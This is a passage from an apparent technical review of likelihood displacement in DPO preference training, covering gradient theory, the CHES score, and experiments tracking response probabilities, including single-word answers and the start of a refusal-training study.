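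These figures overstate the imbalance in a language model because training adjusts the model's parameters, not its probabilities directly. A parameter's effect on a probability equals that probability multiplied by the parameter's effect on its logarithm, so the division by π cancels. In terms of log-probabilities, the two pushes have the same weight, βw, and any remaining imbalance comes from the difference between the norms of *g*⁺ and *g*⁻. That difference can grow during training, because the gradient for an unlikely token stays near full strength while the gradient for a well-predicted token shrinks. But it lowers the preferred response's probability only if the two gradients also overlap.

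### Responses that differ by one token

In *Smaug*, Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) analyzed the case where the two responses are identical except for one token. According to Ren and Sutherland's summary, the preferred response's tokens after the differing one are then guaranteed to lose probability.

For example, suppose the preferred response is "Canberra is the capital of Australia." and the rejected one is "Sydney is the capital of Australia." Training raises the probability of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney" after the same prompt. It also raises the probability of "is the capital of Australia." after "Canberra" and lowers it after "Sydney". The feature vectors that reach the last layer are likely to be similar in the two contexts, so lowering the probability of these words after "Sydney" also pushes it down after "Canberra".

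In this example with invented numbers, the preferred response can lose probability overall. Suppose training changes only the last layer, and each city name is one token followed by six more, counting the full stop. Each of those six tokens has a probability of 0.8 after "Canberra" and 0.5 after "Sydney", with only one alternative token at each position. The feature vectors at matching positions in the two responses have the same length and an alignment of 0.95, and *s* is the step size.

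At each of the six positions, the upward push raises the token's logit by 0.2*s*. The downward push is stronger because the token was less likely after "Sydney", and it lowers the logit after "Canberra" by 0.95 × 0.5*s*, or 0.475*s*. The token's logit therefore falls by 0.275*s* and the alternative's rises by the same amount, which lowers the token's log-probability by 0.11*s*. If each position affects only its counterpart, the total log-probability of the six tokens falls by 0.66*s*.

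If "Canberra" starts at a probability of 0.6 and "Sydney" at 0.2, the log-probability of "Canberra" rises by 0.6*s*. The rest of the preferred response loses slightly more than that, so the log-probability of the whole response falls by 0.06*s*, even though the pair differs only in the word that training was meant to correct.

The shared words lose probability only if they are more likely after the preferred token than after the rejected one. If their probability were 0.8 in both contexts, the upward push would slightly outweigh the downward one, and they would gain a little. SFT on the preferred responses makes a drop more likely, because it trains the shared words only in the preferred context.

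### How one update reaches other text

Ren and Sutherland give a more general account, which splits the effect of an update on any prediction into three factors. Let χᵤ be the text used for the update, and χₒ the text at which the researchers observe the prediction. Each consists of the prompt and the response so far. When each text has a single token to predict, the change in the log-probabilities is

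$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid \chi_o) \approx -\eta\, A(\chi_o)\, K(\chi_o, \chi_u)\, G(\chi_u)$$

where η is the learning rate.

*G* is the residual described earlier, which is also the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. It determines the direction and strength of the update.

*K* is a similarity kernel known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. It contains the inner products between the gradients of the logits at χₒ and those at χᵤ. It therefore measures how much changing the logits at one text also changes them at the other. If training updates only the last layer, *K* reduces to the inner product of the two feature vectors.

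*A* converts changes in logits to changes in log-probabilities by subtracting the average logit change, weighted by the tokens' current predicted probabilities at χₒ.

For a full response, the effects add up over all the tokens in the update. DPO has one such sum for each response and subtracts the rejected response's sum from the preferred one's. It also scales the residuals by βw.

Ren and Sutherland illustrate the kernel with a small network trained on images of handwritten digits. An update that teaches the network to label one image "4" also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as "4". Over a full training run, the network comes to give digits that look alike, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 3, raised probabilities for each other's labels. Likewise, when an update raises or lowers the probability of one response in a language model, it does the same to responses that the model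 processes in a similar way, whether or not they mean the same thing.

The kernel changes as the network learns. Ren and Sutherland assume only that the relative influence of an update on different texts stays fairly stable, which is weaker than assuming a constant kernel.

Ren uses the decomposition to explain why a preferred response's probability eventually declines in off-policy DPO. Training on the preferred response raises its probability strongly. Training on the rejected response paired with it lowers that probability, but usually by less, because the kernel between two different responses tends to be smaller than the kernel between a response and itself. Training on the rejected responses to other prompts also lowers it, through the squeezing effect. Each of these has a weak influence, but a dataset contains thousands of them. Ren assumes that training on other preferred responses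 raises probabilities locally and has little effect on this one.

If this account is right, the decline should get worse late in training, once the rejected responses have become very unlikely. The account also depends on there being many training pairs. Razin and colleagues found displacement after training on a single prompt with one-word responses, so the combined effect of other pairs can't be the only cause.

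### How moving features can lower the preferred token

When a model trains on a single pair of one-token responses, the softmax terms cancel, as described earlier, and only the two tokens' own logits change. For a small step of size *s*, the preferred token's log-probability changes by *s*(1 − *p*⁺ + *p*⁻), where *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected tokens. This change can't be negative. Razin and colleagues prove that if the prompt's feature vector stays fixed, the preferred token never loses probability during training.

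In a real network, training also changes the feature vector. Razin and colleagues model this by treating each text's feature vector as a set of numbers that training can adjust directly, along with the last layer. This simplification, called the unconstrained features model, ignores how the rest of the network produces the features. They also treat training as a continuous process, which is the limit of very small steps.

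Let *h* be the prompt's feature vector and *W*ᵧ the last layer's weights for token *y*, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of the two. Apart from a positive factor, the formula behind Razin and colleagues' first theorem can be rearranged as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log p^+ \;\propto\; (1 - p^+ + p^-)\,\|h\|^2 + \left\langle W_{+} - \bar{W},\; W_{+} - W_{-} \right\rangle$$

Here *W*₊ and *W*₋ are the unembeddings of the preferred and rejected tokens, and *W̄* is the probability-weighted average of all token unembeddings. The term with ‖*h*‖² comes from training the last layer and is never negative. The other comes from moving the feature vector and can be negative.

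The feature vector moves in the direction *W*₊ − *W*₋, which separates the preferred token from the rejected one as efficiently as possible. However, other tokens may match that direction better than the preferred token does. According to the theorem, the preferred token's probability is more likely to fall when the preferred and rejected unembeddings have a large inner product, or when other likely tokens have unembeddings aligned with *W*₊ − *W*₋.

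In an invented example, a vocabulary has three words, each with an unembedding of two numbers. The first number roughly represents how positive the word is, and the second how plain it is.

| Token | Unembedding | Before | After one step, fixed features | After one step, moving features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (preferred) | (4, 2) | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.761 |
| Great (rejected) | (6, −2) | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.030 |
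| Bad | (−4, 2) | 0.160 | 0.158 | 0.209 |

The prompt's feature vector starts at (0.2, 0.8). The difference between "Good" and "Great" is (−2, 4), so a step that favours "Good" over "Great" makes the feature vector less positive and plainer. That change also favours "Bad" over "Good". With an effective learning rate of 0.02, "Good" gains a little probability if only the last layer learns, but loses probability if the feature vector moves as well. The margin between "Good" and "Great" grows in both cases.

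Razin and colleagues prove in their second theorem that, among tokens other than the preferred and rejected ones, the log-probability rises most for those whose unembeddings align best with *W*₊ − *W*₋. Unembeddings often encode meaning as directions, and the preferred and rejected words may share most of their meaning. Subtracting one unembedding from the other removes what they have in common. The remaining direction can have little to do with the preferred word's meaning, so probability can move to an unrelated or opposite word.

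In this example, the squeezing effect with fixed features would mean that pushing down "Great" alone raises "Good", which was already the most likely word. The theorem instead predicts that "Bad" would gain probability because of the direction of its unembedding. A single-token experiment can therefore distinguish the two explanations. The falls in probability that Razin and colleagues observed in such experiments require the features to change.

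### Longer responses and the CHES score

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues' third theorem adds terms that depend on the feature vectors at each position. The preferred response falls faster as the following quantity grows:

$$\sum_{k,k'} \alpha^-_{k,k'} \left\langle h^+_k, h^-_{k'} \right\rangle \;-\; \sum_{k,k'} \alpha^+_{k,k'} \left\langle h^+_k, h^+_{k'} \right\rangle$$

The model uses the vector *h*⁺ₖ to predict token *k* of the preferred response and *h*⁻ₖ′ to predict token *k*′ of the rejected response. One sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the rejected one, and the other compares positions within the preferred response. Each coefficient α is the inner product of the residuals at the two positions and lies between −2 and 2. It is positive when the same logit changes would reduce the model's errors at both positions.

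These terms have the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition. The sum across the two responses is the last layer's contribution to ⟨*g*⁺, *g*⁻⟩, and the sum within the preferred response is its contribution to ‖*g*⁺‖². The terms also contain two of Ren and Sutherland's factors. The feature vectors provide the kernel, and the coefficients compare the residuals. In all three analyses, overlap between the two responses can lower the preferred one's probability, but Razin and colleagues express this overlap in quantities that take little compute to calculate.

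Razin and colleagues found that the coefficients were mostly positive across three models and two preference datasets. They set every coefficient to one, which gives the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, where "hidden embedding" is their term for the feature vector.

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^+, y^-) = \left\langle \sum_k h^+_k,\; \sum_{k'} h^-_{k'} \right\rangle - \left\| \sum_k h^+_k \right\|^2$$

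To compute the score, researchers add up the feature vectors at all positions in each response. They then take the inner product of the two sums and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. If the preferred sum is (3, 1) and the rejected sum is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If the rejected sum is (1, 3), the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement. Scoring a dataset takes one pass of the model over it and no training.

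The score also depends on response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, more than 99% of the inner products between feature vectors from different responses were positive. A longer rejected response therefore tends to raise the score by adding more positive terms. Razin and colleagues also define a length-normalized version, which replaces the sums with averages. If the rejected response is twice as long as the preferred one but has the same average feature vector, the original score is positive and the normalized score is zero.

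Setting the coefficients to one is a practical approximation that the theorem doesn't justify. A token that the model already predicts with near certainty has a residual close to zero and hardly affects training, but the CHES score includes its feature vector at full weight. The score also leaves out the unembedding terms, which drive the drop in the preferred response's probability when responses are single words. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well it predicts displacement in real training runs.

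Razin and colleagues derive a similar formula for any response outside the pair. Its coefficients are harder to characterize, so in general the theory can't predict whether the displaced probability will go to good or bad responses.

### What other training pairs add

Displacement can occur with one pair, but other pairs can make it worse. Razin and colleagues analyze this for datasets of single-token responses in which no prompt appears twice. The effect of another pair on a preferred token is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' feature vectors, multiplied by a coefficient. If the two pairs have no tokens in common, that coefficient is

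$$\alpha = \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}^- \mid x) - \pi_\theta(\tilde{y}^+ \mid x)$$

where *ỹ*⁺ and *ỹ*⁻ are the other pair's preferred and rejected tokens, and *x* is the original prompt.

Suppose the preferred answer to *x* is "Yes", while another pair prefers "Sure" to "Never". If the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10 after *x* and "Never" 0.01, the coefficient is 0.01 − 0.10 = −0.09. Training on the other pair then lowers the probability of "Yes" if the inner product between the two prompts is positive. Razin and colleagues found that all the inner products between prompts were positive in a subset of one dataset of short-answer prompts. Training that favours "Sure" after one prompt also makes it more likely after similar prompts, which leaves less probability for "Yes". The effect is stronger if one prompt's preferred token is another's rejected token.

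This differs from Ren's explanation, in which other prompts' rejected responses cause the harm. With single-token responses, the softmax terms cancel within each pair, so there is no squeezing to carry over from one prompt to another. "Yes" loses probability because training pushes "Sure" up, while pushing "Never" down slightly helps "Yes". Ren's explanation therefore applies only when responses are long enough to diverge.

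### How squeezing and shared features fit together

The two groups disagree about how much the squeezing effect explains. Ren and Sutherland proposed it to explain why confidence in nearly every response declines during off-policy DPO. Razin and colleagues object that in the linear setting where Ren and Sutherland derived squeezing, the upward push on the preferred token counteracts it, so that token's probability can't fall. They conclude that squeezing "does not fully capture" why displacement occurs and that an explanation must include how the features move.

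Ren and Sutherland say that most of Razin and colleagues' conclusions agree with their own and that the main discrepancy is squeezing. They write that the two accounts "do not contradict each other" and leave a fuller analysis to future work. In a thesis completed later in 2025, Ren gives the reply described earlier, that squeezing cancels for single tokens but returns as longer responses diverge.

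The mathematics supports both positions, each in its own setting. For one pair of single-token responses, the preferred token can lose probability only if the feature vectors change. This is no longer true once the responses diverge. In the Canberra example, the preferred response lost probability even though the feature vectors were fixed and only the last layer was trained. This happened because a downward push in one context carried over to a similar context, where the upward push was too weak to cancel it. In a larger vocabulary, that downward push would also raise the probability of the likely alternatives most, which is the squeezing pattern.

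Ren's thesis doesn't establish how much each mechanism contributes in a full language model. Its small experiment with fixed features measured how peaked the predictions became, not whether the preferred sequences lost probability. Training only the last layer of a language model on full-length preference pairs would be a more direct test, because the features would stay fixed and changes in them couldn't explain any drop in the preferred responses' probability.

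## Tracking likelihoods through real training runs

Squeezing and overlapping gradients can both make a preferred response less likely. To check whether this happens in practice, researchers choose a fixed set of responses, pause training at regular intervals and use teacher forcing to score every response under the current model. They then plot how the log-probability of each kind of response changes over training.

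### The probing dataset

Ren and Sutherland tracked an unusually wide range of responses. They drew 5,000 training examples at random from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH (conversations with an AI assistant) and UltraFeedback (responses from models of varying ability). They trained Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.8 billion.

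With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many to track, so Ren and Sutherland took 500 of the training prompts and scored up to 14 kinds of response to each. In one example, a user wants to get rid of a cigarette smell, and the preferred response is a question about what happened. The probing set adds a version that rewords that response but keeps its meaning, another with a similar format but a different meaning, and matching variants of the rejected response. It also includes the model's own answer before training, preferred responses to other prompts, a random English sentence about a dancing purple cat, and strings of scrambled words.

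They scored the responses after every 25 updates, or 100 examples, and averaged the scores for each kind of response over the 500 prompts. These prompts came from the training set, so the model had trained on each one with its preferred response, and poor generalisation can't explain a fall in that response's likelihood.

| Response | During SFT | During DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | Rises throughout | Rises briefly, then falls |
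| Rewordings of the preferred response | Rise slightly, then fall | Fall faster than the preferred response |
| Rejected response | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls faster than its own rewordings |
| Preferred response to another training prompt | Rises slowly | Falls |
| Random English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls | Falls |
| Scrambled words | Fall throughout | Fall |
| Most likely token at each position | Rises | Rises faster than in SFT |

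### What rises during supervised fine-tuning

In the SFT column, likelihood rises early on even for text the model never saw in training, including the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to similarity between the responses, which are all ordinary English, so an update that makes the preferred response more likely also makes the others slightly more likely. The updates shrink as the model learns the preferred response. Competition for a fixed total probability then outweighs the effect of similarity, and the other responses become less likely. Scrambled text hardly benefits from similarity, so its likelihood falls from the start.

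During SFT, the likelihood of a preferred response keeps rising even when the response is paired with another training example's prompt. SFT trains the response directly after its own prompt, and part of the effect carries over to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could contribute to hallucination, because a model may answer one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

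Responses that are similar to the model don't always have similar meanings. When the model was trained on other kinds of response, all the text written by ChatGPT behaved as if it were closely related, regardless of content. Rewordings that kept a response's format also tended to be more likely than those that kept its meaning. A tracked rewording therefore only imperfectly represents the many other ways of giving the same answer.

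The researchers also used the curves to check their assumption that an update's relative influence on different texts stays fairly stable. Calculating the similarity kernel for a language model would take too much computation, so they divided the observed changes in log-probability by the sizes of the theory's other two factors, which gives a lower bound on the kernel's size. This bound stayed fairly stable during both SFT and DPO, which fits the assumption, although the kernel could still change while the bound does not.

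### What falls during DPO

Under DPO, the preferred response lost likelihood more slowly than its rewordings because only it received the upward push, while the rejected response lost likelihood faster than its rewordings because it received the downward push directly. Rewordings of the preferred response also lost likelihood more slowly than rewordings of the rejected one, though the model had trained on neither. The margin between the preferred and rejected responses grew throughout.

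These differences explain the ordering but not why almost all the likelihoods fell. Ren and Sutherland argue that the direct influence of a rejected response is too weak to lower the likelihood of unrelated text so quickly. They propose that squeezing is the cause. If so, the tokens that were already most likely should gain probability.

To test this, they gave the model the prompt and the preferred response up to each position, and recorded the log-probability of whichever token the model ranked first there. The sum of these log-probabilities rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs (passes through the training data), roughly equivalent to a typical top-token probability rising from 0.40 to 0.60. The log-probability of the preferred response had risen by only 40 during SFT.

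These top tokens may not form a sensible response, because the model predicts each one from the preferred text, not from its own output. The result shows that next-token predictions became more concentrated along the preferred text, but it doesn't identify a complete response that gained the lost probability.

The tracked responses can't account for that probability either. A response with a log-probability of −130 has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁷, so reducing it to zero would free almost none. Nearly all the probability belongs to responses outside the probing set. Ren and Sutherland also tried to measure the probability left for everything except the top tokens, but the numbers became too small for the computer to represent, so they filled in the missing part of the curve with a straight line.

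The comparison with SFT also doesn't isolate the effect of DPO's downward push, because DPO multiplies the upward push by β and by the weight *w*. Top tokens became more likely during SFT too, but more slowly. The curves agree with the squeezing account, but an experiment that removed only the downward push would test it better.

### Longer supervised training makes the fall steeper

Ren and Sutherland also varied the amount of SFT before DPO, training on the preferred responses from Anthropic-HH for zero, one or ten epochs. They used the same DPO learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷, each time. The likelihoods of the tracked responses fell faster after more SFT. In all three conditions, the preferred response lost likelihood more slowly than its rewordings, and the rejected response lost it faster than its rewordings.

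They attribute the steeper fall to stronger squeezing, because longer SFT makes predictions more peaked and the rejected responses less likely. A steeper fall would also follow from Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues' argument about models that already fit the preferred responses.

The unrelated responses help to separate these explanations. A close fit to the preferred data explains why the preferred responses fall, but not why unrelated sentences and scrambled words fall faster as well, which squeezing predicts. Even so, ten epochs of SFT change many things about a model, including its internal features, and the experiment doesn't show which changes matter.

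The preferred response also lost probability with no SFT at all, which matches what Razin and colleagues found.

### Measurements from 2026 on small models

Mouiche and Bahi repeated the tracking with Pythia-410M on Anthropic-HH. They started from an SFT checkpoint, trained on about 5,000 pairs for five epochs and measured the changes on held-out data. The preferred response's log-probability fell by 11.90, which made it about 150,000 times less likely. The rejected response's log-probability fell by 26.35, so the margin between the two grew by 14.45. The top tokens' summed log-probability rose by 5.85.

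The log-likelihood of unrelated text fell by 27.55 on average, slightly more than that of the rejected response. This average includes scrambled words as well as real sentences, so it doesn't isolate the effect on plausible alternative answers. But it shows that training against a response can also make unrelated text much less likely.

The direction of these changes is more certain than their size. In a later test with the same model, dataset and training budget, Mouiche and Bahi report a fall of 4.84 in the preferred response instead of 11.90, and they don't explain the difference. The top tokens also gained much less than the 50 that Ren and Sutherland reported, possibly because SFT had already raised those tokens before Mouiche and Bahi's first measurement.

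*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, for much longer on only 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH and recorded the average log-probabilities for those same pairs.

| Epoch | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

The likelihoods of both responses kept falling, but the preferred response's fell more slowly as training went on. It lost about 0.8 for each unit the margin gained between epochs 1 and 100, and about 0.4 after that. Ren's account instead predicts that the decline gets worse late in training, but it relies on the combined influence of thousands of pairs, and 100 pairs may be too few.

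### Code, images and tool use

Most of these curves come from conversational data, where many answers can be equally good. Code is a useful contrast because tests can show whether a program works. In *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences*, Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and two Qwen2.5-Coder models (0.5B and 1.5B) on 2,500 preference pairs. The preferred program was the correct one in one task and the more efficient one in another. They probed the models on 500 training prompts every 100 updates.

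SFT steadily raised the preferred program's log-probability. Under DPO every tracked program became less likely, and the probabilities of the rejected programs and their close variants fell most. The tokens the model ranked highest at positions along the preferred program became more likely, as in Ren and Sutherland's runs. Running SFT first didn't prevent the preferred program from becoming less likely once DPO began.

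For the efficiency task, some of the tracked programs were faster than the preferred one, and DPO made these less likely too. Yin and colleagues nevertheless suggest that DPO after SFT can help a model find better programs than the dataset contains, if the probability moves to a more efficient solution. Their curves can't show whether this happened, because the most likely tokens at successive positions may not form a working program.

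The largest model in these studies is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a vision-language model (VLM) that takes images as well as text. In *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained it with DPO on 10,000 simple image-captioning examples and compared its predictions on 1,000 others before and after training. The total variation distance between the two sets was about 0.45, so roughly 45% of the probability had moved to different outcomes. In the examples they plotted, the top token often ended with more than 80% of the probability.

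This extends the evidence of sharper predictions to a much larger model, but unlike the log-probability curves, it doesn't show whether the preferred captions became more or less likely. Zhang and colleagues also found that entropy dropped steeply during ordinary SFT on captions, which doesn't push down rejected responses, so peaked predictions alone are weak evidence of squeezing. *ACPO* (2026) more directly addresses the fall in the likelihood of preferred responses, or likelihood displacement, which it treats as a problem for vision-language models trained with DPO.

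Tracking the preferred response's likelihood can also help developers choose when to stop training. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) describes 16 DPO runs on agents that complete tasks by calling software tools, with different values of β, learning rates and numbers of steps. One run improved results on airline, retail and banking tasks. Another cut the banking score to 0.01, and a third made the model fail airline and retail tasks it could previously do.

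Across the 16 runs, the margin and the accuracy at ranking pairs were both poorer guides to the best checkpoint than whether the preferred response had become more likely than it was under the reference model. A model can separate the two responses well while losing behaviour that was already correct. But the runs differed in how far they moved from the reference model, so the fall in the preferred response's likelihood may have accompanied the loss of correct behaviour without causing it.

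### Runs in which the preferred response rises

The likelihood of the preferred response falls in some DPO runs and rises in others. Tajwar and colleagues tracked held-out pairs in two runs. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a preference dataset that uses a reward model to stand in for human judges, both responses became less likely throughout training. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. In both settings, SFT on the preferred responses made both responses more likely, and it widened the margin between them less than DPO did.

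They attribute the difference to the response pairs and the model's capacity. UltraFeedback may pair a response from GPT-4 with one from GPT-3.5, so the two often differ more in meaning than two AlpacaFarm responses do. A larger model may also be better able to raise the likelihood of one response while lowering that of the other. The comparison can't show which explanation is right, because the model family, model size, earlier training and dataset all changed together.

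The result also complicates the idea that off-policy data causes the decline. Tajwar and colleagues sampled the AlpacaFarm pairs from the reference model, while the UltraFeedback responses came from other models. Yet the preferred response's likelihood fell in the AlpacaFarm run and rose in the UltraFeedback one. The UltraFeedback data may be less off-policy than it looks, since the Mistral model had already trained on responses from GPT-3.5 and may have assigned similar text a fairly high likelihood. Ren and Sutherland's curves don't help here. They didn't track on-policy DPO because its responses change with each round of generation, which makes a fixed probing set hard to apply.

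Tajwar and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of prompts in a toy bandit problem, where a model chooses a response and immediately receives a reward. They trained the model with IPO. With few prompts, the probability of the preferred response rose and that of the rejected one fell. With more prompts, both probabilities fell, and responses outside the dataset became more likely. The researchers think a model with many prompts to fit lacks the capacity to adjust each response separately. The GPT-2 run shows that a small dataset doesn't guarantee a rise in the preferred response's probability, at least over many epochs.

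Mouiche and Bahi provide some of the few comparisons between small models and 7-billion-parameter models. The table shows their DPO results. They don't name the dataset for the rejected responses, but the Pythia figure matches the one they give for Anthropic-HH.

| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | −6.24 | −10.45 | +4.21 |
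| LLaMA-7B | −0.06 | −0.88 | +0.82 |

They conclude that size alone doesn't determine how far the preferred response's likelihood falls, and the two larger models do differ greatly. However, LLaMA-7B hardly learned the preferences. With β at 0.1, its margin gain of 0.82 lowers the DPO loss for a pair only from 0.69 to about 0.65. The likelihood of its preferred response may have stayed level because the model barely changed.

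Dividing the drop by the gain in margin gives a fairer comparison, and by this measure the larger model did worse. Qwen1.5-7B's preferred response lost about 1.5 for each unit of margin gained, compared with 0.8 for Pythia-410M. On UltraFeedback, LLaMA-7B's preferred response rose by 1.13, the same direction that Tajwar and colleagues found for Mistral-7B, while Pythia-410M's fell by 7.33. Most of the models in these studies have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the results at 7 billion are mixed, so the curves from small models may not hold for much larger ones.

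### Predicting the fall from the pairs

To test whether the choice of pairs makes a difference, Razin and colleagues kept the model fixed and varied the pairs it trained on. They computed the CHES score, their measure of how much the model's internal representations of a pair's two responses overlap, for every pair in UltraFeedback. They selected five subsets of 512 pairs, centred on the 0th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 100th percentiles of the score, and ran DPO separately on each.

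For Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, the subsets' ranking by CHES score exactly matched their ranking by displacement. The higher a subset's percentile, the more the likelihood of its preferred responses fell, though training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. Each result was an average over three runs, and Razin and colleagues found similar patterns with OLMo-1B, with AlpacaFarm and with IPO.

Training the same model on different pairs from the same dataset can therefore produce a rise or a fall in likelihood. This may help explain why experiments on UltraFeedback disagree. Model size also doesn't fully explain Tajwar and colleagues' results, because Llama-3-8B, which is slightly larger than Mistral-7B, showed severe displacement on the high-scoring pairs.

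Razin and colleagues repeated the test with two simpler measures of similarity: the inner product of the two responses' final feature vectors, and normalized edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one response into the other and adjusts for length. Pal and colleagues' work on responses that differ by a single token had suggested that pairs with a low edit distance would cause the most displacement. But neither measure predicted which subsets would make the preferred responses less likely. Nearly all the subsets chosen with them made those responses more likely, and the few decreases were small.

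How similar two responses look is therefore an unreliable guide to how much displacement they cause. The CHES score detects overlap that comparing their words or final vectors misses.

This test is closer to a controlled experiment than a single training curve is, because the researchers chose the data before training. But the CHES score also depends on length. The rejected response was often longer in high-scoring pairs, while the preferred response tended to be longer in low-scoring pairs, so length could account for some of the fall in likelihood. Comparing CHES with the two simpler measures doesn't rule this out, since edit distance adjusts for length and the final feature vectors aren't summed over positions. Comparing pairs with matched lengths but different CHES scores would show how much of the prediction comes from overlap alone.

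## Where the lost probability goes: single-word answers and refusals

Unlike training curves for a fixed set of responses, two experiments by Razin and colleagues show where the lost probability goes. In one, every answer was a single word, so they could read the probability of every possible answer directly. In the other, models responded to unsafe requests, and a judge model sorted the responses into refusals and non-refusals.

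### One prompt and two words

The one-word experiment uses Persona, a dataset of statements that a model must agree or disagree with. Razin and colleagues give the example "Doing bad things is sometimes necessary in order to accomplish important goals". The model is asked whether it would say this and answers with one token.

Razin and colleagues first gave three models, OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, a short round of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, all about whether the ends justify the means. For statements that endorse that view, the target was a random choice of "No", "Never", "Maybe" or "Perhaps". For the others, it was a word such as "Yes", "Sure" or "Certainly". They then did ten DPO runs for each model and word pair (one preferred word and one rejected). Each run trained for 100 steps on one randomly chosen prompt. They discarded any run in which the loss rose at some step, so unstable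 training can't explain the results.

The table shows the largest drop in the preferred word's probability between any two steps, averaged over the runs, and the notable words that gained probability.

| Model | Preferred / rejected | Preferred word's probability | Gains with a similar meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Spellings of "yes" | None |
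| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space | Spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Spellings of "yes" | None |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Spellings of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Spellings of "yes" | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Spellings of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest drop in the table is harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03. "Yes", "yes" and their versions with a leading space are separate tokens. By step 100, "yes" with a leading space had gained 0.69 on average, and "yes" without one had gained 0.26. The model still gave the same answer in a different written form, which is called benign displacement. A researcher who tracked only the token "Yes" would have mistaken this for a collapse.

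Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" made "Yes" more likely, even on prompts to which the model should have answered no. Within five steps, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.40 on average, and "Yes" was among the three biggest gainers in all eight stable runs. This displacement is catastrophic because probability moved to the opposite of the correct answer.

### How long the wrong answer lasts

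The rise of "Yes" in OLMo-1B was brief. By step 25, the probability of "no" with a leading space had risen by 0.90 and that of "No" with a leading space by 0.09, and these two tokens were still the biggest gainers at step 100. Stopping after five steps would have made the model much more likely to agree with statements it should reject. After the full run, it was very likely to answer no, though with a different spelling.

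Other falls in the table were also temporary. "Sure" dropped to 0.39 at some point in the Llama-3-8B runs, but by step 100 it was 0.86 above its starting probability. The words with a different meaning also gained less consistently. At step 5, "Maybe", "No", "Never" and "Perhaps" were each among the top three gainers in only one of the five stable runs.

The table measures each fall from a high point, which may come after the start of training. In OLMo-1B's runs with "Yes" preferred over "No", "Yes" gained 0.87 in the first five steps, then lost most of that gain but still finished 0.18 above where it began. Comparing the model only before and after training would show no displacement of "Yes".

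Razin and colleagues also repeated the experiment with IPO instead of DPO, and separately without the initial SFT. With IPO, training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" again made "Yes" more likely. "Yes" gained probability in all ten runs, by an average of 0.50 at step 25, before "no" with a space took over. Without SFT, this didn't happen in OLMo-1B, but it did in Gemma-2B, where "Yes" was among the top gainers at step 5 in seven of ten runs. The wrong answer can therefore gain probability even in a setting this simple, but whether it does depends on the model and its earlier training, and the gain may not last.

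### Why preferring "No" to "Never" can favour "Yes"

Training moves the prompt's feature vector along the preferred word's unembedding minus the rejected word's, which favours the tokens best aligned with that direction. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the subtraction removes much of their shared negative meaning. What remains may reflect other differences, such as "No" being a more common reply to a yes-or-no question. "Yes" is also a common reply, so it could gain too. If "Yes" is preferred to "No", the subtraction leaves the difference between agreeing and disagreeing, so other spellings of "yes" gain.

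This interpretation of the directions is plausible but untested. Razin and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two unembeddings points along the preferred word's own unembedding, and how much is at right angles to it. For "No" and "Never" in Gemma-2B, the two parts had lengths of 0.16 and 3.14, so almost none of the push on the feature vector was towards "No" itself.

However, the part at right angles was larger than the other part for all six pairs in the table, including those with only benign displacement. In Llama-3-8B, it was about 1.4 times as large for "Yes" and "No" and only 1.1 times as large for "Sure" and "Yes", but of these two pairs, only the second caused words with a different meaning to gain probability. The measurement helps explain how probability can reach an unrelated word, but it can't be used to predict which pairs will cause this. That would require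 checking which other likely tokens align with the direction.

### Training a model to refuse

The second experiment tested whether the same thing could happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues took two models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and used DPO to make them refuse more unsafe requests. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 prompts that a safe model should refuse. They removed 15 prompts, trained on about 370 and tested on about 65.

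Each model generated two responses to every prompt. A judge model labelled each as a refusal or a non-refusal, and refusals counted as better. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose between them. Because the models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals for more than 70% of prompts.

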